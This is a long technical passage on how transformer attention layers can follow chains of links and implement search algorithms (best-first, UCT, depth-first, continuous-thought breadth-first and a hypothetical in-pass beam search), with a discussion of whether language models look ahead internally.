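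Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, give a theoretical explanation for a similar task, in which half of the links are in the input and the network has to store the other half in its weights. For example, a text may say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, but leave out that a quarterback plays football. They prove that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a model of gradient descent, needs either data or computation exponential in k if it sees only chains of the full length. If the data also includes shorter chains, a transformer whose depth grows logarithmically with k can learn the task with data and computation polynomial in k. The short chains can come first or be mixed with the longer ones.

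The two results fit the behavior of induction circuits, whose parts help little until all of them are in place. If only the last symbol is scored, learning the first two hops of a three-hop chain doesn't improve a network's score.

### The circuits in Muşat's networks

Muşat then analyzed three networks that had learned three-hop chains with the curriculum. Each had 12 layers with one head per layer, and only four of those heads were useful. The first useful head linked the two symbols in every pair, as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. Beyond this head, the circuits differed between networks.

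Three heads would have been enough. For example, the first head could store in each pair's second position the symbol that came before it. In the next useful layer, the second head could retrieve B for the final A and D for the position of C. In the third, the last head could use B to find the position of C and copy D from there to the final position. The networks used four heads, the same number as a simple hop-by-hop circuit, which needs one to link the pairs and one for each hop. Given the differences in wiring, the count alone doesn't show that the networks worked hop by hop.

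To check the circuits, Muşat replaced the attention of the eight idle heads with a fixed pattern and forced the four useful heads to attend exactly where the proposed circuit specified. The mean squared error stayed below 0.05. When Muşat also removed a useful connection, the error usually rose to between 0.17 and 0.89, but removing the first head left it at 0.1 or less. The intact network still needs the first head to help the later heads find the right positions, which Muşat had already set in this test.

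A 24-layer network trained on four-hop chains learned to retrieve the symbols one at a time. After 450 passes through the training data with little progress, an induction circuit formed abruptly in layers 14 and 21 and retrieved the first symbol. A head in layer 22 soon retrieved the second, and heads in layers 23 and 24 later retrieved the third and fourth. Each new head built on those before it, which may explain why the network ended up with one head per hop. A curriculum that rewards each hop in turn does little to favor a shorter circuit.

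Muşat also derives a minimum depth by assuming, as a simplification, that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. The stretch of the chain that a position has information about can then grow in both directions and at most triple in each layer, so D hops need at least log₃(2D) layers. Three hops therefore need at least two layers and 40 need at least four. The bound ignores the causal mask and assumes that vectors can hold unlimited information, so real networks probably need more layers.

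Large language models could follow such chains without special training. Muşat gave them lists of equations such as a = 3, b = a and c = b, with several chains interleaved, and asked for the answer without any written steps. They were almost perfect on chains of up to five equations. But when Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained models with reasoning switched off, none solved even the one-hop task at the largest input size. The results may differ because each variable in Muşat's lists has only one definition, whereas a token in the k-hop task can occur many times and only its latest earlier occurrence counts. Muşat reverse-engineered only the small networks, so it's unknown whether the language models used one hop per layer, doubling or something else.

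### Why following links is not yet search

In the k-hop task and in Muşat's chains, every step has exactly one correct continuation. Attention scores all the positions to find it, but only on how well each one matches the pointer. Neither task requires judging how promising a step is or discarding alternatives.

Reachability involves alternatives, since a node can have several outgoing links, but Merrill and Sabharwal's network follows all of them at once, without ranking or dropping any. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) point out that graph search, unlike following a predetermined chain, requires choosing among branches, remembering where the search has been and backing up when a branch fails. They also study how depth extends the look-ahead of depth-first search.

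Doubling also takes more memory when paths branch. If every node leads to three others, paths of eight links can end in as many as 3⁸ = 6,561 different places. Storing them all takes more positions or longer vectors. If the network keeps only some, it needs a score for how promising each partial path is to select the right ones.

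## Which search algorithms have been built from attention layers?

A language model can write each step of a search into its text instead of holding every branch in its internal vectors. On the next pass, its attention heads can look up where the search has been and which options remain. Researchers have worked out explicit weights that carry out several search algorithms this way. In every case, attention does part of the search and something outside the network does the rest.

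### Best-first search in three layers

The simplest construction comes from Kim and colleagues. At each step the network selects a state, and the environment returns that state's children and value. The value is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the average reward of the endpoints below the state. The network learns a child's value only by selecting that child, so it ranks unvisited states by their parents' values. Kim and colleagues call this greedy leaf sampling. It is a form of best-first search because the network can return to any option it passed over.

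Suppose a root R has the children E and F, and E has the children G and H. The network has selected R, which has a value of 0.4, and then E, which has a value of only 0.1. In simplified form, the text so far is

select R 0.4 children E F select E 0.1 children G H select

The network has to output the state that comes after the last "select".

Layer 1 identifies which states the search has visited. Each state token attends equally to all the "select" and "children" markers before it, which averages their values of −1 for "select" and +1 for "children". A state right after "select" has one more "select" than "children" before it, so its average is negative (−1 for R and −1/3 for the second E). For a state in a list of children, the markers cancel and the average is 0.

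In layer 2, each state token attends to the most recent value before it, which for a listed child is its parent's value. F therefore gets 0.4, while G and H get 0.1. Each state has its own slot in the vector. The layer's MLP writes the fetched value into that slot if the token is a listed child, or −1 if it is a visited state.

In layer 3, a head at the last "select" attends equally to all six state tokens and combines their slots.

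| State | Contribution as a listed child | Contribution as a visited state | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | none | −1 | −1 |
| E | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
| F | 0.4 | none | 0.4 |
| G | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| H | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |

Attention averages, so the actual scores are a sixth of these totals, but their order is the same. The network outputs F, so the search leaves the branch below E and returns to an option it had passed over. The network has no stored frontier, so its first two layers recompute it from the text on every pass.

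In this construction, attention keeps track of the search, and the final comparison of scores makes the selection. The environment generates and evaluates the alternatives, and a loop repeats the process by feeding each output back into the text.

In the idealised transformer described earlier, the MLP can compute any function, but here it sometimes has to distinguish values that are very close together. For example, the 50th visited state has 50 "select" and 49 "children" markers before it, so its mark is −1/99, or about −0.01, which the MLP has to distinguish from exactly 0.

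The separate slots also make the network's width depend on the size of the search, though the number of layers stays at three. For a search of at most T steps, with at most B children per state, the text can contain up to TB + 1 states, and the construction needs vectors with 10 + TB entries. That is 110 entries for 50 steps in a binary tree, but 10,010 for 1,000 steps with ten children per state.

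### A search that balances trying and exploiting

Ranking options only by value can keep a search in one promising region while it ignores branches it has barely tried. Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use, often deals with this through a rule called UCT. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the child with the highest

average value + c √(ln(2n) / m)

where n counts the visits to the parent, m counts the visits to the child, and c sets how much the rule favours rarely visited children. Suppose the parent has had 10 visits and c is 0.1. A child with 8 visits and an average of 0.50 scores 0.56, and a child with 2 visits and an average of 0.45 scores 0.57. UCT picks the second child because its average is less certain.

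Kim and colleagues implement this rule in 12 layers with vectors of 26 + 7TB entries, or 726 for the 50-step binary tree. The network writes out the path from the root to the state it selects, one state per pass. Layers 1 to 4 add up the values and visits from all earlier steps. Layers 5 to 9 match children to their parents and collect the children of the path's current state. Layer 10 computes the UCT scores and gives unvisited children an infinite score so that they are selected first. Layer 11 starts each path at the root, and layer 12 ends the path at the first state the search hasn't visited.

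Attention can average but not count, so the construction has to find the number of steps indirectly. In layer 1, a head attends equally to the start token and to one marker from each completed step. The start token's share of the attention shrinks as steps are added, and the MLP inverts that share to recover the number of steps. Later layers multiply their averages by this number to get totals. The MLP also computes the logarithm, division and square root in the UCT formula, using the numbers that attention gathers.

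Using a different rule for choosing a path requires changing only the formula in layer 10. However, writing out paths can make the text grow with the square of the number of steps, while the text for the three-layer search grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### What networks learned from search records

Kim and colleagues also trained eight-layer transformers on 14,000 records of such searches, in binary trees and small mazes. Each step in the records included a numbered list of all unvisited states, so the networks could choose from the frontier without having to work it out. This made the task easier than in the proofs.

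On new problems, the networks did about as well as the algorithms they had learned from. Kim and colleagues also checked whether they made the same choices by comparing the probabilities that the network and the algorithm gave to each next state. These were close for algorithms that choose directly from the frontier, but much further apart for those that follow a path from the root. One reason is that the records left out the path, so the network had to work through the whole path rule in a single pass. Another is that the path algorithms make random choices, and the order in which two states are visited often doesn't affect the outcome. Equal success rates are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the same algorithm.

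The networks worked on searches somewhat longer than those in training, but did worse as the difference grew. Deeper trees were the hardest change.

Kim and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-8B a more realistic task, which was to get from one academic paper to another by moving, at each step, to a paper by one of the current paper's co-authors. They fine-tuned it on searches in which Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored the options and a UCT program selected among them. They measured how often each version of Qwen3-8B reached the target, both when it selected papers itself and when a UCT program did.

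| Selection by | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.262 | 0.500 |
| UCT program | 0.286 | 0.548 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that targeted training unlocks the model's ability to search, but much of the gain in the table seems to have come from better scoring. When the UCT program selected, the success rate nearly doubled after fine-tuning, even though the selection rule hadn't changed. Replacing the model's own selection with the UCT program made little difference in either column, and those small differences could be due to chance, since each figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.07 to 0.08. The candidate papers came from a database, so the model didn't have to invent alternatives.

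### Depth-first search in two layers

Ma and Sojoudi use attention for more of the search. Their prompt lists the links of a whole directed graph, followed by the target and the starting node. The network then writes down the nodes it visits, including those it returns to when it backtracks. Nothing outside the network lists the current node's children, so attention has to find them in the prompt.

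The first layer works like a previous-token head. The position that holds the end of a link copies the link's starting node from the position before it, so it contains the whole link. In the written trace, each position copies the previous node, so it contains the whole move.

The second layer has two heads. The forward head finds all links that start at the current node and adds 2 to the score of each node they lead to. It also subtracts 2 from a node's score each time that node already appears in the trace, so only unvisited children have a positive score. The backtracking head finds all moves into and out of the current node. For each move in, it adds 1 to the score of the node the search came from, and for each move out, it subtracts 1 from the score of the node the search went to. A completed trip to a child and back leaves the child's score at 0, so only the parent keeps a score of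 1.

In the five-node example, with links from R to E and F and from E to G and H, the scores develop as follows.

| Trace so far | Unvisited children | Parent | Next node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, E, G | none | E: 1 | E |
| R, E, G, E | H: 2 | R: 1 | H |
| R, E, G, E, H, E | none | R: 1 | R |
| R, E, G, E, H, E, R | F: 2 | none | F |

The network goes forward whenever it can, because going forward scores 2 and backing up scores 1. Attention finds the alternatives, rules out those already visited, and retrieves the way back. The scores encode only the order in which depth-first search tries moves, and don't estimate which child is closer to the target.

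This exact cancelling depends on linear attention in the second layer, which uses the dot products directly as weights, without a softmax. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a head can add and subtract counts. Ordinary attention would return an average, as in the construction by Kim and colleagues.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that for one layer to find even the only link leaving a given node, the product of its number of heads, vector size and bits of precision must grow in proportion to the number of links. That number can be as large as N², where N is the number of nodes. With two layers, a product on the order of N log N is enough. The one-layer proof uses the same game between Alice and Bob as the proof for induction heads. Alice encodes one bit in the end node of each link, and Bob chooses the start nodes so that only the link whose bit he wants leaves the query node.

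The bound is on how much information one layer can deliver to one position. It doesn't imply that the two-layer network has fewer parameters or runs faster, and Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that it does. The bound also depends on the two ends of a link being separate tokens. If one token contained the whole link, a single layer could match the start and copy the end, as it can when an earlier layer has joined them.

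### Looking ahead before each move

Extra layers let the network check how close each child is to the target before it moves. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network of Ma and Sojoudi can recognise a target up to

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

links ahead. The horizon L is 2 for three layers, 5 for five and 33 for eight. The second layer stores, for both ends of every link, which nodes are at most one link away. Each middle layer doubles that distance, much like the pointer doubling described earlier, and the last layer checks whether the target is in a child's set. If several unvisited children pass, the network takes the first in a fixed order. If none does, it continues with ordinary depth-first search.

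The check only gives a yes or no, so the network may not take the shortest route. Suppose links lead from the current node to both X and the target, and another leads from X to the target. With a horizon of 2, both children pass. If X comes first in the order, the network makes two moves to reach a target that was one link away.

The theorem on look-ahead therefore doesn't guarantee a faster search. Ma and Sojoudi calculate the benefit for a stricter rule that always picks the child with the shortest unvisited route to the target. They define efficiency as the length of the shortest route divided by the number of moves made. In a graph with 100 reachable nodes, the worst-case efficiency under this rule is about 1 per cent for a horizon of 1 and 21 per cent for a horizon of 33. They don't claim that their network follows this rule.

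The construction also drops the causal mask, and the numerical precision it needs grows quickly. The stored sets are counts of routes, and each doubling layer multiplies these counts together, so the number of bits they need roughly doubles with each layer. For eight layers and 100 nodes, the bound in the proof allows for counts of about 444 bits, while language models often compute with 16. An MLP that reset every positive count to 1 would probably remove most of the need for extra precision, but the construction doesn't include one.

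### Learning depth-first search from examples

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find the weights of the two-layer search under favourable conditions. They fix the first layer and use an idealised, continuous version of gradient descent to train only the matrices that determine where the two second-layer heads attend. All the training examples use one small graph with its nodes relabelled in every possible way. In each example, the trace visits the children of one node in turn and returns to it after each visit, so the network sees only correct moves.

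Under these conditions, the network learns to make valid depth-first moves on every graph with the same number of nodes, although it trained on only one shape of graph. In an experiment with 16 nodes, Ma and Sojoudi tested more than 64,000 situations from 300 random graphs, and the network eventually chose correctly in all of them. Situations where the current node also had a link back to its parent took about 500 times as long to get right as the rest. Such a link also raises the parent's score in the forward head, so the parent competes with unvisited children until the heads have separated.

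The starting weights also matter. Ma and Sojoudi start two of the four trained matrices with slightly larger entries on the diagonal, so each node initially matches itself slightly more strongly than it matches other nodes. If all entries start out equal, the backtracking head may never become active, depending on how the training procedure treats a score of exactly zero. The theorem shows that gradient descent can reach this search procedure from a suitable start, but not whether a transformer that starts with all its layers untrained would learn it.

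### Learning to search from success alone

Transformers don't always need examples of correct moves to learn to search. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, study a network that must find a goal in a tree it can't see. At each node, it is told which node it has reached and whether that node is internal, a wrong endpoint or the goal. It then moves up to the parent or down to one of k children. Reaching the goal earns a reward, and repeating a move at the same node or making an impossible move ends the attempt.

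One attention layer with two heads is enough for this task. The first head finds earlier visits to the current node and retrieves the moves made there, and the network lowers those moves' scores. On a first visit nothing matches, so the head reads a filler entry that contains no move. The second head uses the node's label to favour going up at a wrong endpoint and going down at an internal node.

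The two heads' effects have to balance, because softmax divides the first head's attention among the moves already tried. Suppose a node has three children and the first head divides a total penalty of 30 equally among the tried ones. The second head adds 1 to each child's score and gives "up" a score of −3.

| Children tried | Each tried child | Each untried child | Up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
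| 0 | none | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | −29 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −14 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −9 | none | −3 |

The network tries all three children and then goes up. If the total penalty were only 9, the first three rows would lead to the same choices, but in the last row each tried child would score −2. The network would then repeat a child and fail.

This explains why Yang and colleagues train in two stages. In a tree with a single level below the root, the goal is always among the untried children, so the network never has to back up from a node whose children have all failed. They prove that training on such trees gives nearly perfect results on them, but that the success rate falls by a factor of about k with each additional level. They then train only the penalty, on trees with two levels, and the network succeeds with high probability on deeper trees, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance. In their experiments,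 they trained on trees with one and two levels and tested on trees with up to four. The results broadly agreed with the theory.

Some moves may also be more likely than others to lead to the goal. Yang and colleagues show that trying the likelier moves first then gives the shortest successful search on average, and that this is the best policy when early success is rewarded more than late success. In their experiments, networks trained with this kind of reward learned such an order. However, the order is the same at every node, so the network still doesn't evaluate a particular branch by what it has found there.

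In this setting, training determines how strongly the heads act, but the researchers decide most of what the heads can compare. The first head can match only node identities, and the second only labels. Each past step arrives as one vector containing the old node, the move, the new node and its label, so one layer is enough, while Ma and Sojoudi's network needs a first layer to join the two ends of a link. The environment supplies the tree and carries out the moves, including the move back to a parent. Ma and Sojoudi's network has to infer that move from its trace.

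### Holding a whole frontier in one vector

In all these searches, the network chooses a single token at the end of each pass, so it can visit only one node at a time. In the five-node example, depth-first search needs seven moves to get from R to F. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, by Hao and colleagues (2024), instead proposes feeding the model's final vector straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. This vector, called a continuous thought, can represent several nodes at once.

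Suppose the five entries of a vector stand for R, E, F, G and H. The search starts with (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which contains only R. A head uses this vector as its query, finds every link that starts at R, and adds the nodes at the ends of those links. The result is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so the search finds F after one pass. On the next pass, the query matches links that start at R, E or F, much as the summed "fruit" and "vehicle" queries earlier matched either kind of item. If the MLP caps each entry at 1, the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Each pass expands all the nodes found so far, as in breadth-first search.

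If the vector has one entry per node, its length must grow with the graph. Shorter vectors can represent nodes by random directions, but the nodes then interfere with each other. For example, if a vector of 768 entries is the sum of m random directions, each of length 1, a node in the sum scores about 1 when a head looks for it, while absent nodes score around 0 with a standard deviation of √(m/768). For 10 nodes, the standard deviation is 0.11, which leaves a clear gap between the scores of present and absent nodes. For 100 nodes it is 0.36, and about three in a thousand absent nodes would score above 1.

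The sum also doesn't record how the search reached each node. It can show that a route to the target exists, but the network has to recover the route another way. In this scheme, the prompt supplies the links, attention generates the new nodes, and repeated passes extend the search. The network doesn't need to score or select nodes until there are too many for the vector to hold.

Ma and Sojoudi describe a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that two-layer transformers can learn to decide reachability with continuous thoughts that combine several routes in this way. The proof covers a small network on a specific task, so it doesn't establish that a larger language model trained to use continuous thoughts stores a frontier in them. The larger model could follow one likely route and still often answer correctly. A direct test would remove one node's contribution from the vector and check whether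 the nodes reachable only through it disappear from later vectors.

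## Could one forward pass run beam search?

The searches described so far take at least one forward pass per move. In 2020, John Maxwell argued that a language model might learn to search within a single pass, before it writes anything. Maxwell thought GPT-3's training, which consisted only of predicting the next word of existing text, could reward something like beam search.

### A poem that needs a rhyme

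In Maxwell's example, the model has to continue a poem about cheeses. A decent model might give the highest probability to "orange", but hardly anything rhymes with it. "Marigold" looks less likely at first but leaves many ways to finish the rhyme.

Maxwell compares two models on this poem. "Naive GPT" predicts the next word without looking ahead. "Beam search amplified GPT" runs beam search with naive GPT's probabilities, finds the distribution of first words among the surviving completions, and outputs a weighted average of that distribution and naive GPT's own. Beam search finds many completions that start with "marigold" and few that start with "orange", so the average moves towards "marigold", the word in the real poem. Training also raises the probability of "marigold", so here it moves naive GPT towards the amplified model's predictions. Maxwell claims that the weights might come to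 contain a computation like the one that produces those predictions.

Beam search also seemed unusually easy for a transformer because it needs only a few dependent steps, while gradient descent and simulated annealing need many. The number of layers would still limit how far ahead the search could look. Maxwell also pointed out that attention, like beam search, picks out high-scoring data, processes it and passes it on.

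Maxwell worried that a model which had learned to look ahead to solve chess problems in its training text might reuse this ability to plan in contexts where nobody expected it.

### Beam search with a width of two

Suppose the first word can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After A, three continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. After B, they have 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The main numbers come from Hugging Face's guide *How to generate text* (2020), from which Maxwell took a diagram of beam search. In the guide, A is "nice", B is "dog", and the continuation of "dog" with probability 0.9 is "has".

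As in the earlier two-word example, greedy search picks A and misses the best phrase, ending with one whose probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search with a width of 2 drops C and keeps A and B. It then has six candidates, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15 after A, and 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02 after B. It keeps the two best, 0.36 and 0.20.

With a real vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, two partial solutions have 74,000 continuations. The search doesn't need to rank them all together, because it can keep at most two continuations of any one partial solution. *Translating Similar Languages* (2020) describes the version that uses this limit, which extends each of β sequences with β possible next words and keeps the best β of the β² candidates. With a width of 2, there are four candidates per step.

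### Where would the candidates be stored?

An ordinary language model that ran beam search from the latest word in one forward pass would have to keep all its partial solutions in a single vector, the one at the last position. Earlier positions can't attend to the latest word, so any continuations stored there were computed without it. A plan made earlier could still be useful.

Attention can't select among candidates stored in the same vector, because a head gives each position a single weight and can't favour one part of a vector over another based on the scores they contain. The MLP would have to compare the scores and move the highest-scoring candidates into the right slots, while attention could only bring in information from the text. Maxwell's analogy with attention therefore fails for the selection of high-scoring data, which is where it is most appealing.

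Attention can select among candidates only if they are at different positions. This requires blank tokens after the text, like those in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for reachability. There doesn't seem to be a published construction of beam search proper in one pass, so the design below only illustrates what one might involve. Each step of the search has six blank positions, four for candidates and two for survivors. Each step's positions come after those of the step before, and its survivors come after its candidates, so the causal mask never blocks a necessary read.

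### Generating and scoring continuations

At the start of a step, each candidate position copies a survivor from the previous step. Two positions copy A and two copy B. One position in each pair then adds the most likely continuation, and the other adds the second most likely.

Scoring the candidates is the hardest part of beam search to fit into a network. When a program runs beam search on a language model, it makes a complete forward pass on each partial solution to get the probabilities of the next token. A network can't contain a full copy of itself, so it would need a predictor that fits in a few layers. An MLP could store which words tend to follow which, or an induction head could look up what followed the same word earlier in the text. These predictions would usually be worse than the whole network's, and poor scores would lead the search to keep the wrong candidates.

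Even finding the two most likely continuations is difficult. A language model scores the whole vocabulary only after its last layer, so the lightweight predictor would have to propose a few words without those scores.

Adding up the scores is easier, because the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. B's score of −0.92 and its continuation's −0.11 give −1.02, allowing for rounding. A layer can add the new log probability to the slot that holds the old score.

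### Keeping the best two

One head can retrieve the best candidate by using the candidates' log scores, multiplied by some factor, as its attention scores. Retrieving the second best is harder. Softmax always gives a higher score more weight, so a head that uses the same scores can blend the second-best candidate into its output but can't weight it more heavily than the best.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove that this is expensive to repair afterwards. Suppose a head with n entries reads T positions, and the network has to recover the item with the k-th highest score, where k is at least 2 and much smaller than T. To do so with an error of at most ε, the MLPs need a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as

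ε^(1 − (T − k − 1)/(n + 1))

For the second-best of 1,000 items and a head with 64 entries, the exponent is about −14.3, so halving the permitted error raises the bound by a factor of about 20,000. The bound rises this steeply because very different sets of items can produce nearly the same blend, and the MLP has to tell them apart. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, training made the top-scoring item much easier to recover from a head's output, in the best case reducing the recovery error to 8 per cent of its value before training.

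The theorem doesn't rule out beam search, though. It assumes that the items greatly outnumber k, so it doesn't apply to a shortlist of four. It also concerns a single head, and several heads in successive layers can avoid the problem by masking. The first head finds the best candidate and records its address. In the next layer, a second head subtracts a large penalty from the score at that address and then finds the best remaining candidate. The network of Yang and colleagues similarly lowers the scores of moves it has tried.

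The table shows this for the four candidates, with the log scores multiplied by 10.

| Candidate | Probability | Log score | Weight in first layer | Weight in second layer | Rivals that outrank it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, best continuation | 0.36 | −1.02 | 99.7% | 0% | 0 |
| A, best continuation | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.3% | 94.7% | 1 |
| A, second continuation | 0.15 | −1.90 | under 0.1% | 5.3% | 2 |
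| B, second continuation | 0.02 | −3.91 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3 |

Masking takes one layer per survivor, so a beam of ten needs ten successive layers just to select.

The last column suggests a faster method based on counting how many rivals outrank each candidate. The best candidate has no rivals above it and the second best has one, so a beam of width k keeps every candidate with fewer than k rivals above it. Mohsenvand built a layer that finds the largest item in a set by counting this way. Trained on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95 per cent of sets of up to 16,384 items. But that layer keeps a vector for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items, so it isn't a standard transformer layer.

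A standard transformer could gather the scores at one position and use an MLP to compare them in pairs. Four candidates require six comparisons. A beam of ten has 100 candidates and requires 4,950, so this method uses fewer layers but needs wider ones. The network also needs a rule for ties, since A's second and third continuations both have a probability of 0.15.

Trained networks may not use either method. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines small transformers that learned to sort numbers. In those that relied on a single attention layer, the head attended most to the next number in sorted order but also to some larger ones. The network could give the right answer even when the head attended most to a wrong number. The paper's hypothesis is that attention picks a set of candidates and that the MLPs and the final matrix choose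 among them. This set resembles the shortlist in beam search, but the network outputs one number and doesn't need to keep the other candidates.

### Carrying the histories

The pass outputs only the next word, so each survivor's vector must include a record of the candidate's first word. If the winning candidate is "dog has", the network must output "dog". The head that selects a survivor can copy this record along with the rest of the vector. When both survivors come from the same parent, the parent's record is copied to both.

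Soft attention makes these copies slightly wrong. In the table, the second head takes 5.3 per cent of its content from the other continuation of A. Both candidates begin with A, so only the second word is blurred. If the candidates had different parents, their first words would mix too. If each step preserved 90 per cent of a record, 43 per cent would be left after eight steps, unless an MLP corrected it along the way.

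For a poem, each partial solution has to store more than its first and last words, because whether a word fits depends on the metre and on the word it has to rhyme with. It could store more of its history or a summary of it, but a longer record leaves less room for everything else.

### How far ahead could it look?

In this illustration, each step needs e layers to generate and score the continuations and k layers to select k survivors by masking. Suppose the network also needs r layers to read the text beforehand and to produce its prediction afterwards. With L layers in total, the number of steps is

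(L − r) / (e + k), rounded down

For a 96-layer network with r = 24, this gives the following horizons.

| Layers to generate continuations | Width 2 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 steps | 12 steps | 6 steps |
| 10 | 6 steps | 4 steps | 3 steps |

These figures depend on guesses about e and r, but they show the trade-off. A better predictor takes more layers, so the search has to be shorter. Using ranks instead of masking would make the width matter less, but it would require much wider MLPs.

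The search also has to stop at the last layer, whether or not its sequences are finished. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) describes a widely used implementation that instead stops once it has found k finished sequences and returns the best of them. If the rhyme comes eight words later and the search inside the network can look only six words ahead, it ends before it can distinguish "orange" from "marigold" by their rhymes.

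Each layer has its own weights, so the network would also have to learn to generate, score and select continuations separately for each step of the search. A looped network, which reuses its layers, would avoid this.

### Why reachability is easier

Transformers can solve reachability in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the path length. This result doesn't directly carry over to beam search, because a reachability network can merge paths. If A and B both lead to X, the network only has to record that X is reachable. In beam search on text, "A X" and "B X" are different partial solutions with different scores, and different words may be likely to follow them. They can take up both places in a beam of two.

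Beam search also drops partial solutions permanently, unlike the search of Kim and colleagues, which can return to any option it passed over. Its choices at one step therefore determine what it can consider at the next. The doubling method works because a network can compute the second half of a path at the same time as the first, but in beam search, the starting points for the second half aren't known until the first half is complete.

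There is a special case in which doubling would work. If the probability of a word depended only on the word before it, the network could store the best score S(i, j) for getting from word i to word j in a fixed number of steps, and double that number with the rule

S′(i, j) = the largest value of S(i, k) + S(k, j) over all words k

This is the reachability rule with scores in place of yes-or-no bits. It would find the best sequence exactly, without a beam. But a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens has about 1.4 billion ordered pairs, and the next word in real text depends on much more than the word before it.

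### Would an ideal predictor need to look ahead?

Even if some weights could carry out a short beam search, training might not favor them. In the discussion of Maxwell's argument, the commenter capybaralet pointed out that GPT-3's training scores each next-word prediction and never feeds the model its own output. The correct probability of the next word already reflects everything that might follow it, so a model that has this probability can't improve it by searching.

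In the example with A, B and C, the continuations of A have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.50, the probability of A. Those of B add up to 0.40, the probability of B. A model that adds up every continuation therefore gets back the first-word probabilities it started with, even if those probabilities are wrong.

Beam search changes the prediction only because it drops continuations. Suppose the amplified model weights the two surviving continuations by their probabilities, 0.36 and 0.20, and averages the result equally with the original distribution. The probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.43, B rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and C falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the original probabilities were correct, this makes the predictions worse, raising the average loss from 0.94 to 0.98 nats.

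Maxwell replied that nothing could improve a perfect predictor, but that real models are imperfect during and after training. If writers chose A, B and C with probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, the same change would reduce the average loss from 0.91 to 0.84 nats. The model can make this kind of error in the poem. A poet avoids "orange" because the lines after it would be bad, and a model that hasn't learned this may still assign a low probability to every line that could follow "orange". If the model concentrates probability on a few good continuations of a word, that is then evidence that the poet chose it. Whether beam search helps on average depends on how often the model's errors are of this kind.

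capybaralet allowed that a network might use approximations to beam search to estimate the correct probability efficiently. nostalgebraist, the blogger whose account of information flow appeared earlier, was more doubtful. On that view, Maxwell has to assume that the network contains a predictor which is good in other respects but ignores the future, plus a separate search that corrects it. There is no obvious reason for the computation to divide up like this, especially if look-ahead helps only a little and takes many parameters.

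A model can look ahead by adding up the probabilities of several futures instead of choosing the best one. Another commenter noted that a model has to consider the following word whenever it chooses between "a" and "an". Suppose the next noun will be "pear" with a probability of 0.45, "apple" with 0.30 or "orange" with 0.25. A search that keeps only the most likely future, "pear", predicts "a". But "an" has a probability of 0.55, because it goes before both "apple" and "orange". Training on the next word rewards a model for adding up the alternatives here, while a narrow beam would drop some of them.

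### How predictable is text?

nostalgebraist also compared language modelling to weather forecasting. Even the best possible forecast gets worse quickly as it extends further ahead, and a predictor that is impressive over a short range does little better than guessing over a few times that range. One reason is that writers tell their readers things that the readers couldn't have worked out from the text so far. Another is that the model has only the text and doesn't know who wrote it. The model's continuation and the author's will almost certainly diverge after a few words.

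If a model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.3 at every step, the chance that it samples the next eight words correctly is about 7 in 100,000.

Maxwell replied that look-ahead doesn't have to predict the future accurately, as long as it improves the next-word prediction. This seems right for the poem, where it is enough to know that rhymes for "marigold" are easy to find. Maxwell also thought that a byline or title gives the model evidence about the author. nostalgebraist answered that such information is only more text, which may be false, and that an author can write in many voices. Maxwell responded that people can often judge who wrote something anyway, so a model could in principle do it too.

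They also discussed whether a network that had learned to look two words ahead might need only a small change to look further. nostalgebraist didn't expect this of transformers. As described above, each extra step needs new layers with their own weights, which supports that doubt.

### Learned concepts as an alternative

The commenter who raised "a" and "an" thought language models look ahead very often, perhaps always, but without beam search. A model could use concepts that span many words, such as the rhythm of a sentence, the idea it expresses or a familiar phrase. It would work out which of these fits the text so far and choose the next word to match.

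For the poem, a model could learn that "orange" is a bad word to end a line on. It could also choose a rhyme first and write the line towards it, which researchers later found one language model doing. Either way, it wouldn't have to build the line word by word inside the network, so the limited horizon would matter much less.

Maxwell had already considered that learning which words are easy to rhyme might be simpler than beam search, and called such solutions learned heuristics. These seemed less worrying to Maxwell, because a model can't easily apply a rule about rhymes to a different kind of problem. The commenter then asked whether it would count as internal optimization if a model considered several possible directions for a text in parallel and picked the most likely one. Maxwell answered that it is probably a matter of degree, and that the important question is whether the ability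 carries over to unexpected domains. A general procedure like beam search would carry over more easily than a collection of rules about language.

### What ordinary beam search can tell us

The failure of external beam search on a language model is weak evidence that the model runs one internally. OpenAI didn't appear to offer beam search for GPT-3, and Maxwell speculated that this might be because the model already looked ahead internally, so an external search added nothing. But beam search can also fail because it favors likely text, and people don't write by always choosing likely words. A Hugging Face guide notes that beam search can work well when the length of the output is fairly predictable, as in translation, but tends to produce repetitive text in open-ended writing. When Hugging Face ran it on GPT-2 with a width of 5, the output soon began to repeat itself.

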